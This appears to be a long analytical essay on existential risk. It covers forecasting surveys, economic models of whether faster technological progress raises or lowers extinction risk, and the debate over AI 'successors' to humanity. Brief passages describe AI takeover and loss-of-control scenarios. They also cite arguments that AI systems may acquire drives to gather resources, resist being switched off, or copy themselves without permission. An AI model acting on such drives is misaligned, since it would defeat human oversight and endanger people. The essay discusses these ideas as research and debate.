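Published opinions about extinction risk differ widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews the research and finds that extinction from natural causes is extremely unlikely, but that human-made risks are far more uncertain. Researchers have little evidence to work with, because some of the events are very rare, others have never happened, and others would involve several disasters interacting. For engineered pandemics, two specialists judged the likelihood of extinction "extremely low", while Ord put the existential risk from them at 1 in 30 for the coming century.

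In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in short-range forecasting). According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. For extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, hardly changed either group's views.

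Newer surveys mostly concern AI. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad, depending on the wording. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* reports a median answer of about 5%. In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found a median of 70% among 89 people who had attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical of the public or of researchers.

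The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has forecasts from May and June 2026, but they concern a much smaller disaster.

| Who answered | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at an Oxford conference, 2008 | Human extinction by 2100 | 19% |
| 80 experts, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| 89 superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or something equally bad | about 5% |
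| 89 people at a Harvard event, 2026 | Unimpeded AI development causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 70% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 70% |

The table is not evidence of a trend, because the questions and the people differ from row to row. Most of the questions also have a single deadline, so the answers, like Leslie's estimate for the next five centuries, do not show when the danger is greatest.

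Forecasts for several dates would be more useful. If someone in 2022 had put the risk of extinction at 1% by 2050 and 6% by 2100, the implied risk would be about 0.04% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards, so that person would expect the yearly risk to rise. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts about pandemics for 2030, 2050 and 2100, but estimates a single yearly rate from them for a time of perils and does not test whether the rate changes.

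Repeating a survey can show how opinion changes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a survey of AI researchers that ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute is questioning a panel of AI experts and superforecasters over three years. If their estimates rise, the danger may have grown, or they may have learned more about a danger that already existed.

### How one estimate fits opposite trends

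Any estimate of extinction risk for this century is compatible with very different long-term risks. Suppose the experts' 6% is the risk for the whole century. The total risk over ten centuries is then about 12% if the risk halves every century, about 46% if it stays at 6%, and about 91% if it grows by a quarter each century.

Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) found the same problem in a much more elaborate analysis of the chance that civilisation will suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. He compared three kinds of model. One has a time of perils, another lets civilisation move between states with different risks, and in the third the hazard depends on how technology and governance develop. He used the limit on natural extinction risk from Snyder-Beattie et al. and the extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament as inputs.

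The median answers ranged from about 1% to 49%, and nearly all of the difference came from the choice of model. When he allowed for uncertainty about how forecasts of extinction relate to collapse, the forecasts hardly changed the models' starting assumptions. He concludes that a single figure for long-term risk mainly reflects its author's assumptions.

Models of collapse and recovery show a similar spread. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. Civilisation was technologically active for about 38% to 100% of its lifespan, depending on factors such as its form of government, resource use and the hazards it faced. How fast it used up resources and how much it recovered after a collapse usually mattered most. These results can help identify what to protect, but they don't show which of the ten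 futures is likely.

### What data would reveal a trend

The best data would be the complete histories of many civilisations. Demographers distinguish three patterns of survival. In Type I, most deaths come in old age, so the risk of death rises with age. In Type II, the risk is the same at every age. In Type III, which many fish follow, most deaths come early and the survivors are fairly safe. A time of perils would look like Type III, with age counted from the invention of dangerous technology.

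*The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* finds a Type II pattern among past farming civilisations, and cites work by Anders Sandberg that also found no sign that risk rises with age. But Kemp's data on states show the risk rising for about the first 200 years. The answer can therefore depend on what researchers count, even with hundreds of completed histories, and there are none for technological civilisations.

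Near misses are more common than extinctions, so a change in their frequency would be easier to detect, but detecting it would still take a long time. Suppose historians found 8 nuclear near misses in one forty-year period and 16 in the next. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce an increase at least that large about 8% of the time. Governments also keep near misses secret, sometimes for decades, so recent ones are probably missing from the count.

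Researchers must also decide what counts as one event. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group that estimated the chances of possible precursors to existential catastrophe, found 12 years in which a pandemic met its threshold, but such a pandemic began only four times. Counting years instead of outbreaks would make pandemics seem three times as frequent.

Another option is to measure the causes of risk directly. Sotos uses E for the number of people able to end civilisation and P for each one's yearly chance of doing so, so we could track whether E grows faster than P falls. If the hazard were falling, laboratories might detect and contain new diseases faster than the ability to make them spreads to more people.

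Some of these measurements exist, but they don't show a single trend. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the world's nuclear arsenals shrank from over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500, although tension between the nuclear powers has grown. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide and now put the chance that one will hit the Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. Tracking the asteroids lowered the estimated risk but didn't change their paths. Biotechnology has made dangerous organisms easier to create. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. They warned that immune systems might fail to stop such bacteria.

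To combine such measurements into one trend, researchers would need to know how likely each danger is to kill everyone. Without that, they cannot say whether the reduction in nuclear warheads outweighs the growing number of people who can engineer a virus.

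## Does faster technological progress raise or lower total risk?

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technological progress could raise total risk, even if new technology is dangerous. Some dangerous technologies already exist, and a civilisation that develops slowly is exposed to them for longer before it reaches anything safer.

In the abstract of the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, dated December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". Aschenbrenner wrote the first version, usually dated 2020, alone, and an earlier joint version appeared in 2024.

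### Time spent at each level of technology

In their simplest model, the yearly hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Technology keeps advancing and passes through each level once. The cumulative hazard X is therefore the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress, so 1/Ȧ is the number of years it takes to gain one unit of technology. The chance of survival is e^(−X), and doubling the speed at every level halves X.

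Suppose civilisation must pass through a range of technology levels where the hazard is 0.2% a year, and every level beyond that range is safe. If this takes 100 years, the cumulative hazard X is 0.2 and the chance of survival is about 82%. If it takes 50 years, X is 0.1 and the chance is about 90%. If civilisation stays within the range forever, it has no chance of lasting survival.

Faster technological progress can look reckless while the annual risk is still rising, because it makes the next year more dangerous. It lowers total risk only because people also leave the dangerous levels of technology sooner. Speeding up before the dangerous period begins barely reduces total risk, since it mostly makes that period start earlier.

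The result also depends on some higher level of technology being safe. If the hazard were 1% a year at every higher level, catastrophe would be certain at any speed, and faster progress could bring it forward. A civilisation that stopped at a level with a hazard of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that moved on quickly to the 1% levels would last little more than a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten the life expectancy of a civilisation that cannot survive for ever.

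In borderline cases, permanently faster technological growth makes survival possible. Suppose the hazard is 10% per century divided by the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls too slowly and eventual catastrophe is certain. If technology grows with the square of time, the cumulative hazard from the end of the first century onwards is 0.1, which leaves about a 90% chance of survival.

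The model assumes that technology never goes backwards, so it leaves out reversion and collapse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might drop at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the past century again. In the example above, a civilisation would have a 67% chance of surviving two crossings of the dangerous stretch, each taking a century, and a 14% chance of surviving ten.

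### When richer societies buy more safety

Unlike the arguments so far, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives a reason to expect higher levels of technology to be safer. As people grow richer, they may give up more consumption for safety. The hazard could then rise at first and later fall, following an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The curve is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

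In this model, A is also the most that people could consume. They actually consume C = Ax, where x is between 0 and 1. They give up the rest by banning risky products, for example, or by paying for pandemic detection. The yearly hazard is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same, while halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter. So if technology doubles and people go on consuming the same amount as before, the hazard halves. A fall of this kind is possible whenever β is greater than α.

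A planner chooses x to give people the best expected future, with later years counting for less. The choice depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 1 − 1/C, where C = 1 is the level of consumption at which life is barely worth living. A year at C = 10 is worth 0.9, and consuming ten times as much raises that only to 0.99. People at C = 10 therefore gain little from more consumption but would lose a lot by dying.

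Once the planner starts to make sacrifices, the last one must cost as much as it gains. This gives

δ = C^(1−γ) / (βv)

where v is the value of the future. When γ is above 1, v levels off while C keeps growing, so the hazard falls fast enough to leave some chance of lasting survival. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow. When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a level above zero. Most economic estimates put γ above 1.

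Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with γ = 1.5 and technology growing by 2% a year. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. It peaks at a little under 0.2% about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. The hazard doubles every 35 years as it rises but eventually takes about 170 years to halve as it falls, so roughly nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak. Jumping ten years ahead in technology today would raise the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points.

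Growth must also continue for a very long time. With the same settings, lasting survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. Steady growth of 2% a year meets that condition, but it cannot go on forever. If growth ended 1,000 years after the peak, the hazard would stay at about 1 in 40,000 per year, and civilisation would last about 40,000 more years on average. If growth continued for 10,000 years, the remaining hazard would be practically zero.

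Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites findings that health takes a growing share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But much of this spending protects the people who pay for it. Protection against extinction mostly benefits other people, and Nielsen expects markets to supply too little of such safety.

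Rivalry between states could weaken the link further. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter argued that fear of conquest can lead states to develop dangerous weapons no matter how rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

### Thorstad's objection to the first version

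Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, according to *Summary*, a forum digest of his *High risk, low reward*. But he objects that in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version the hazard depends on consumption, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology. People can reduce pollution by consuming less, but that wouldn't by itself make an engineered virus harder to build.

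The later versions partly meet this objection, because the hazard now rises with technology itself, even if people consume the same share of what they could consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model is robust to the criticism.

However, this result depends heavily on the assumption that β is greater than α. Replacing x with C/A turns the hazard into δ̄ A^(α−β) C^β, which then falls as technology advances if consumption stays the same. The model thus assumes that a society can always make itself safer by spending the proceeds of new technology on protection. If α were instead 2 and β were 1.5, doubling technology while keeping consumption the same would raise the hazard by about 41%. In that case, people could avoid catastrophe only if their consumption fell towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way for civilisation to end.

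So Thorstad can accept that the new model includes technological danger and still doubt that protection is strong enough to overcome it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what follows if protection is strong enough, but they have no measurements of α or β.

### When invention itself is dangerous

Faster progress leaves total transition risk unchanged if each invention is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, but haste may make inventions more dangerous.

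Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by multiplying the hazard by Ȧ^ζ. The exponent ζ measures how strongly the yearly hazard responds to the speed of progress. Doubling the speed multiplies the transition hazard by 2^ζ per year but halves the number of years, so the total changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If people make no extra effort at safety, faster progress lowers the total when ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged when ζ is 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1.

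The next table adds transition risk to the earlier stretch of technology, where the state risk is 0.2% a year and crossing would take 100 years at today's speed. In the last two columns ζ is 2, so doubling the speed doubles the transition hazard for the whole crossing.

| Years to cross | Survival with state risk only | Transition hazard 0.05 at any speed | Transition hazard 0.05 at today's speed, ζ = 2 | Transition hazard 0.8 at today's speed, ζ = 2 |
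|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45% | 43% | 44% | 37% |
| 200 | 67% | 64% | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | 82% | 78% | 78% | 37% |
| 50 | 90% | 86% | 82% | 18% |
| 25 | 95% | 90% | 78% | 4% |

With state risk only, faster progress is always safer. Adding a transition risk that doesn't depend on speed lowers the chance of survival, but faster is still safer. In the fourth column, the safest speed is twice today's, and in the last column it is half today's. Stopping for ever ends in extinction in every column, because the state risk never ends.

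The December 2025 version states the general condition in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the growth rate that minimises risk can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. That rate can still be well below today's, so 2PM's commentary goes too far in treating the paper as a case against slowing down at all.

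Safety spending can make faster experimentation less harmful. In the model, the planner responds to faster experimentation by giving up more consumption, and the same sacrifice reduces the danger from every experiment under way. Once the planner has begun sacrificing consumption, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. The assumption that one sacrifice makes every experiment safer is reasonable for measures such as testing wastewater for new diseases, which can detect a leak from any laboratory, but it does not hold for protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that they have not studied transition risk thoroughly.

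### When waiting makes people safer

The case for speed also weakens if safety improves with time rather than with technology. Suppose laws and institutions improve at a pace that doesn't depend on technology, and divide the hazard by (1 + t)² after t centuries. Let the hazard start at 10% per century and otherwise rise in proportion to technology. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the chance of lasting survival is about 82%. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls too slowly and the chance is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an example of this form to show that their main result can fail.

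*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a reason to expect something similar in practice. Harms may be harder to address once a technology is widely used, so introducing it slowly gives people time to learn about the dangers, write rules and develop remedies such as vaccines.

A delay lowers total risk only if it reduces later risk by more than the extra time adds. A one-year pause at an annual hazard of 0.2% adds 0.002 to the cumulative hazard. If a cumulative hazard of 0.2 still lies ahead, the work done during that year must reduce it by more than 1% for the pause to lower the total.

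Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this reasoning to AI. In his scenario, a company that develops AI at full speed over 18 months has a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of it, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The company could instead spend some months using all its computing power for safety research before starting its original schedule. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year's delay the company could follow that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety.

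Gan calculates how productive safety research must be, at minimum, for this plan to keep monthly risk under a cap and the delay within one year. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it achieved nothing, the pause would add months of state risk without reducing the transition risk.

### A hazard that keeps growing

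*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, considers an economy run by AI in which nobody works to reduce the side effects of growth. In one version, the annual extinction hazard is ε × ln C, where C is consumption and ε sets how strongly consumption raises the hazard. If consumption starts at C = 1 and grows at a rate g, the hazard after t years is εgt and humanity lasts √(π/(2εg)) years on average, so quadrupling the growth rate halves humanity's average survival time.

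If ε is 0.001, humanity lasts about 280 years on average with growth of 2% a year, but about 72 years with growth of 30%. Yet faster growth makes people more likely to reach any given level of wealth. With 2% growth, consumption takes 345 years to rise a thousandfold, and humanity has about a 30% chance of surviving that long. With 30% growth, it takes 23 years, and the chance is about 92%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point about the time spent at each level still holds, but faster growth no longer helps humanity to survive for ever, because the danger rises without limit as wealth increases.

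In the version where the hazard has a ceiling, faster growth makes the hazard reach it sooner. From then on, people's life expectancy is one divided by the ceiling, whatever the growth rate.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much danger a planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends on risk aversion (their θ, which plays the same part as γ above). The following results assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and that the planner discounts the future by 3% a year.

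| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable one-off risk of extinction | Earliest acceptable date, if extinction is certain | Highest acceptable ceiling on the yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 0.009% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 0.00004% |

When θ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even enormous wealth cannot compensate for much risk of death. If the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with these preferences rejects AI unless the effect is too small to show up in the calculation. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, θ above 1 instead leads the planner to spend heavily on safety.

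But these figures compare AI with a world that has no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would object that the present world is not safe. Suppose a planner whose utility is already close to its limit faces a background hazard of 0.1% a year, and AI would remove it. With a 3% discount rate, the planner should accept a one-off risk of up to about 3%, even if AI made nobody richer. That is more than ten times the 0.28% in the table. If AI left the background hazard in place, this argument would not apply.

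### The break-even danger of science

Clancy asks whether faster science makes people better off, not whether it lowers total risk. He assumes that biology will eventually allow small groups to make deadly viruses, and that from then on each person faces an extra yearly chance d of dying in a biological catastrophe. Pausing science for a year would delay this danger by a year, but also delay improvements in income and health.

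His simplest calculation concerns a child and a grandchild. An extra year of danger costs each of them a fraction d of a lifetime's wellbeing. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The costs and benefits are equal when

2d = 0.125% + 0.261%

so the break-even danger is about 0.2% a year. Clancy's preferred model puts it at 0.12%, which in today's population would mean an average of about ten million deaths a year. From the forecasts in the 2022 tournament, he estimates that the real figure will be between 0.002% and 0.04%, so science comes out well ahead.

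The possible end of civilisation makes the answer less clear. The biology experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do. In one version of the model, someone who trusts the experts and values the long-term future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to go faster. Someone who trusts the superforecasters would need to value the future far more highly to reach that conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' forecasts.

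In the basic calculation, faster science always adds danger because it brings the perils forward and nothing ends them, but the forecasts suggest that they might end. Clancy uses the experts' answers to estimate the yearly chance that an engineered disease will kill more than 1% of humanity as 0.18% before 2030, 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.05% after that. He calls this weak evidence because there were only 14 such experts and most of the changes in risk are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. If the later fall is real and science causes it, faster science could also shorten the perils.

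### Which assumptions decide the answer

| Assumption | Effect of faster progress |
|---|---|
| The hazard depends only on the level of technology, and falls fast enough at high levels | Lowers the total risk |
| The hazard keeps rising with technology, and nothing offsets it | Catastrophe is certain anyway, and usually comes sooner |
| All the danger comes from inventions that people will make sooner or later, and haste makes none of them more dangerous | None |
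| Haste makes inventions more dangerous | Raises transition risk but lowers state risk, so the total can go either way |
| Safety depends mainly on the passage of time | Can raise the total risk |
| Richer societies spend enough on protection, and it works | Usually lowers the total risk |

No one has measured the quantities needed to decide between these cases. The argument for speed is strongest when new technology would help remove an existing danger, such as nuclear arsenals, and weakest when people could reduce a new technology's risks by studying it first.

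These results all concern progress as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, like Bostrom, think it may be safer to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Clancy quotes, thought in 1955 that any separation of useful techniques from harmful ones would probably break down within a decade. But even a few years of separation could matter if they allowed a vaccine to arrive before the disease.

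## Does the possibility of return weaken the claim that human and machine values conflict?

Most arguments about the speed of progress assume that everyone wants humanity to survive. Some people, however, would accept its replacement by intelligent machines. The few who would welcome it hold machine-oriented values, which rank the growth or spread of machine intelligence above the interests of biological humans. Critics expect these values to conflict with ordinary human ones.

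If a posthuman civilisation can return to human conditions, the replacement might be temporary, and the conflict might then matter less. That depends on what the two sides disagree about and what exactly would return.

### Cosmists and Terrans

In his 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis expects the conflict to end in war. He predicts that the main political question of this century will be whether to build "artilects" (artificial intellects) with abilities far beyond any human's. He calls supporters Cosmists and opponents Terrans. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains.

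De Garis bases his idea of an artilect's power on a comparison of processing speeds. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 10,000 connections that signal up to 10 times a second, for a total of up to about 10¹⁶ signals a second. A handheld machine that stored one bit on each atom and switched it every quadrillionth of a second could perform 10⁴⁰ switches a second, a trillion trillion times as many. De Garis grants that speed alone would not make the machine intelligent. He expected such storage by about 2020, but the largest solid-state drives of the mid-2020s hold roughly a billion times less. The conflict he describes could still begin with machines only slightly more capable than people.

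Cosmists think human concerns look trivial in a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and they want artilects to explore and understand it. Building these machines would also give non-religious people something like a religion. De Garis adds that curiosity, business and military rivalry will make the work almost impossible to stop, though this is not a reason to want artilects.

Terrans fear that artilects would see people as pests and exterminate them. Engineers would probably evolve artilects by trial and error instead of designing every part, so nobody could predict how they would behave. Terrans also object that the Cosmists would be risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. The Cyborgs hope to avoid the clash by turning everyone into an artilect, but Terrans would be horrified to see their children become so alien, and would treat the Cyborgs as enemies too.

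In de Garis's account, the Terrans have to strike before artilects exist, because afterwards they would lose. The Cosmists foresee this and arm themselves, and the war kills billions. He gets that number by extrapolating the trend in deaths from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million) through the First World War (20 million) to the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars chosen for their size are a poor basis for a forecast, and no war in the 81 years since 1945 has been as deadly as the Second World War.

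De Garis also asks his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. Between 40% and 60% usually say yes, and he describes himself as deeply torn. But people who attend a talk on artilects are not typical of the public, and voting for one side does not show a willingness to kill people on the other.

This war is between two groups of humans, and it starts before any artilect has values of its own. Whether the machines' goals would conflict with ours is a separate question, because people could go to war over whether to build machines even if those machines would be peaceful.

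### The dispute over AI successors

The same disagreement now appears in milder form. Dan Faggella, founder of Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, wants people to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining this as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other qualities. But few people think that a genius's life matters more than anyone else's, and a very capable machine that felt nothing might have no moral value of its own.

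Others think that whether humans should step aside for machines depends on whether the machines are conscious. Martin Rees, who once feared that civilisation would not survive this century, discusses this idea with Faggella in The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. According to the show notes, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse and potent future, rather than losing our species. But there is no accepted test for machine consciousness, so people could step aside for successors that experience nothing.

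Supporters of succession do not welcome every successor. In a conversation recorded in January (Nonzero, 2026), Faggella and the writer Robert Wright discussed which kinds of succession to avoid. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors, where the former congressman Brad Carson objected that AI could remain "just a tool for us". The article calls for a new humanism to resist the "AI successionists".

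The philosopher Émile Torres, one of the movement's main critics, argues in Jacobin (2025) that many technology leaders, including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, share a worldview in which replacing humans with digital posthumans counts as progress. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* sets out Torres's distinction between "terminal" extinction, in which our species disappears for ever, and "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Bostrom's extinction family of scenarios covers only the final kind. Someone who opposes only final extinction can therefore say they oppose human extinction while working to replace *Homo sapiens*.

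Tech Policy Press' critique *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* also distinguishes replacing the species with uploaded people from replacing it with AIs that have no connection to any individual person. It says that Thiel does not seem to endorse replacement by such AIs, but that the idea has become very popular in Silicon Valley. People who hope to be uploaded expect to survive the change, so their values may be closer to a Cyborg's than to a Cosmist's.

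Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group several of these beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL, whose T stands for transhumanism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. A broad label can mislead, since someone may want a longer life or sharper senses without wanting to replace anybody. Interviews and symposia show that some influential people favour succession, but cannot show how many do.

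### Ćirković's reply

In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) denies that progress beyond the present human form threatens humanity. The critic Adam Kirsch, in his book *The Revolt Against Humanity*, pairs transhumanists with radical environmentalists because, in his view, both look forward to a world without us. Ćirković replies to Kirsch that most transhumanists consider the extinction of ordinary humans neither desirable nor inevitable.

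However, he defines a transhumanist as anyone who thinks knowledge can improve the human condition, which would include most doctors and engineers. Most people in so large a group are harmless, but that is little evidence about the few who want machines to take over.

Ćirković's main argument is that, in evolution, new forms of life do not have to drive out older ones. Bacteria flourished after more complex cells appeared and gave them new places to live, and birds diversified alongside mammals. He concludes that calling AI the next step in evolution does not imply that it will exterminate us.

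This shows that replacement is not inevitable, but the examples compare very large groups, whereas humanity is a single species. Birds as a whole have survived the rise of mammals, yet cats helped to wipe out Lyall's wren on a New Zealand island in the 1890s. Other human species are a closer comparison. Neanderthals and several others shared the planet with *Homo sapiens* a hundred thousand years ago, and none survives, although researchers disagree about how much our ancestors were to blame.

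Ćirković also quotes Robin Hanson, who argues that future AIs will be our descendants and that natural selection favours instincts to help one's descendants, however strange those descendants are. But it favours these instincts because descendants carry their ancestors' genes, which AIs do not. Hanson could say that AIs inherit our culture instead. Even so, what natural selection favours does not settle what people should value. Parents who love their children may also still object to being killed by them.

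Ćirković thinks humanity could not stay as it is for long, with AI as a tool. People would have to stop cultural and biological change, perhaps by banning advanced AI research or space settlement, and a liberal society that refused to change might not survive a fanatic with a weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom also doubts that development could stop permanently below the posthuman level. These difficulties are real, but they do not show that Carson's proposal must fail, since people could keep changing without handing control to machines.

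Elsewhere, Ćirković has argued that AI is not in itself an existential threat, though he accepts that the transition to a postbiological world will bring risks that deserve attention. De Garis's war would take place during this transition, so it could still happen even if Ćirković is right about the eventual relations between humans and machines.

### Whether machines would have reasons to fight

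A second reassurance comes from Ćirković's view that postbiological beings would lose most biological motives. In *Against the Empire*, he criticises writers who expect posthumans to pursue the same Darwinian ends by new means. He contrasts an "Empire-State", which keeps colonising new territory, with a "City-State", which stays compact and tries to use its resources more efficiently. He thinks beings that do not compete for mates or pass on genes would prefer the City-State.

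Whether AIs would lack such motives depends partly on how they develop. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will act on AI systems and give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich find this unconvincing as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Dog breeders, for example, choose which animals reproduce and have made dogs tamer than wolves. Developers who keep only helpful AI systems might have a similar effect.

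In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry reports that three biologists and AI scholars have since challenged this view in a paper about "Evolvable AI", but still thinks that AI wants "nothing much". The comparison with breeding holds only while people control which systems survive. If AIs could copy themselves without permission, the ones best at spreading would become more common, whatever their developers intended.

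Machines without any inherited drive could also come into conflict with people. Bostrom has argued elsewhere that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to gather resources and to avoid being switched off. An AI whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers.

Even Ćirković's peaceful City-State uses the resources of its home planetary system, which in our case would include the Earth and the Sun. The Earth receives only about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's output, so machines that cared even slightly about people could leave us our share while giving up almost nothing, but machines that didn't care at all would have no reason to. A lack of biological motives makes hatred or a lust for power less likely, but it doesn't give machines a reason to protect us.

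### The argument from return

In a note to *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom writes that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* might not be an existential disaster if new intelligent life "continues and expands on what we valued in old biological humanity". Ćirković similarly argues that a world without us could still have our values.

| | What people valued survives | What people valued disappears |
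|---|---|---|
| ***Homo sapiens* survives** | Humanity continues and keeps its potential for a good future | A horrible tyranny lasts for ever |
| ***Homo sapiens* disappears** | Successors carry on what people valued | Successors care about other things, or there are none |

By Bostrom's standard, only the right-hand column contains existential catastrophes. Terrans would also object to the bottom-left cell, because they want the human species itself to survive.

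The possibility of return seems to offer Terrans some comfort. The argument would run as follows:

1. The conflict between human and machine-oriented values is grave because machines might replace humanity permanently.
2. A machine civilisation that had replaced humanity would be posthuman.
3. A posthuman civilisation may return to the human condition.
4. So the replacement of humanity need not be permanent.
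5. So the conflict is less grave than it seems.

This argument is a reconstruction, and only its third step comes from Bostrom. The first step is based on what the critics seem to fear. De Garis's Terrans strike early because they expect no second chance, and Torres's terminal extinction is permanent by definition. The second step applies Bostrom's criteria to a world of machines, and the last two steps are inferences he does not draw.

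Even if every step of the argument were correct, it would show only that less was at stake. Suppose one neighbour wants to cut down a wood and another wants to keep it. If the trees would grow back in fifty years, the second neighbour has less to lose, but the two still want different things.

### What a return could bring back

The first step leaves out much of what makes the conflict grave. De Garis's Terrans would kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. A strike that killed 4 million and removed all danger from artilects would save lives on average if the chance of artilects exterminating 8 billion people was otherwise above 1 in 2,000. If the strike led to a war that killed 4 billion, that chance would have to be above one half. Many people would reject this reasoning altogether, because it treats killing as no worse than failing to prevent deaths. A return to human conditions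 thousands of years later would not change either figure, because it would not bring back the dead.

The move from the third step to the fourth assumes that a civilisation in the human condition must contain humans. Bostrom defines that condition by its level of technology and economy. A billion machines of ordinary intelligence that wore out after 80 years and often suffered might fall within it, in which case a civilisation could return to the human condition without any humans. But if the absence of biological people counts as a profound enough change to make the machines' world posthuman, the civilisation has not returned until there are people again.

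Machines might be able to recreate people. A human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, but turning it into a child is much harder than storing it. In 2003, scientists cloned a Pyrenean ibex from frozen cells three years after the subspecies had died out, and the newborn lived for only a few minutes. They needed living relatives of the ibex to provide eggs and carry the pregnancy. Machines recreating humans would need substitutes for the eggs and the pregnancy, and the children would need someone to raise them.

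Uploaded people who moved back into biological bodies would be the most convincing case of return, because they might remember human life and miss it. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that nobody can survive uploading, because a copy of you cannot be you. If two copies were both you and one died, you would be both alive and dead, which is impossible. If this is right, putting an upload into a new body would only create another copy, and the original person would still be dead.

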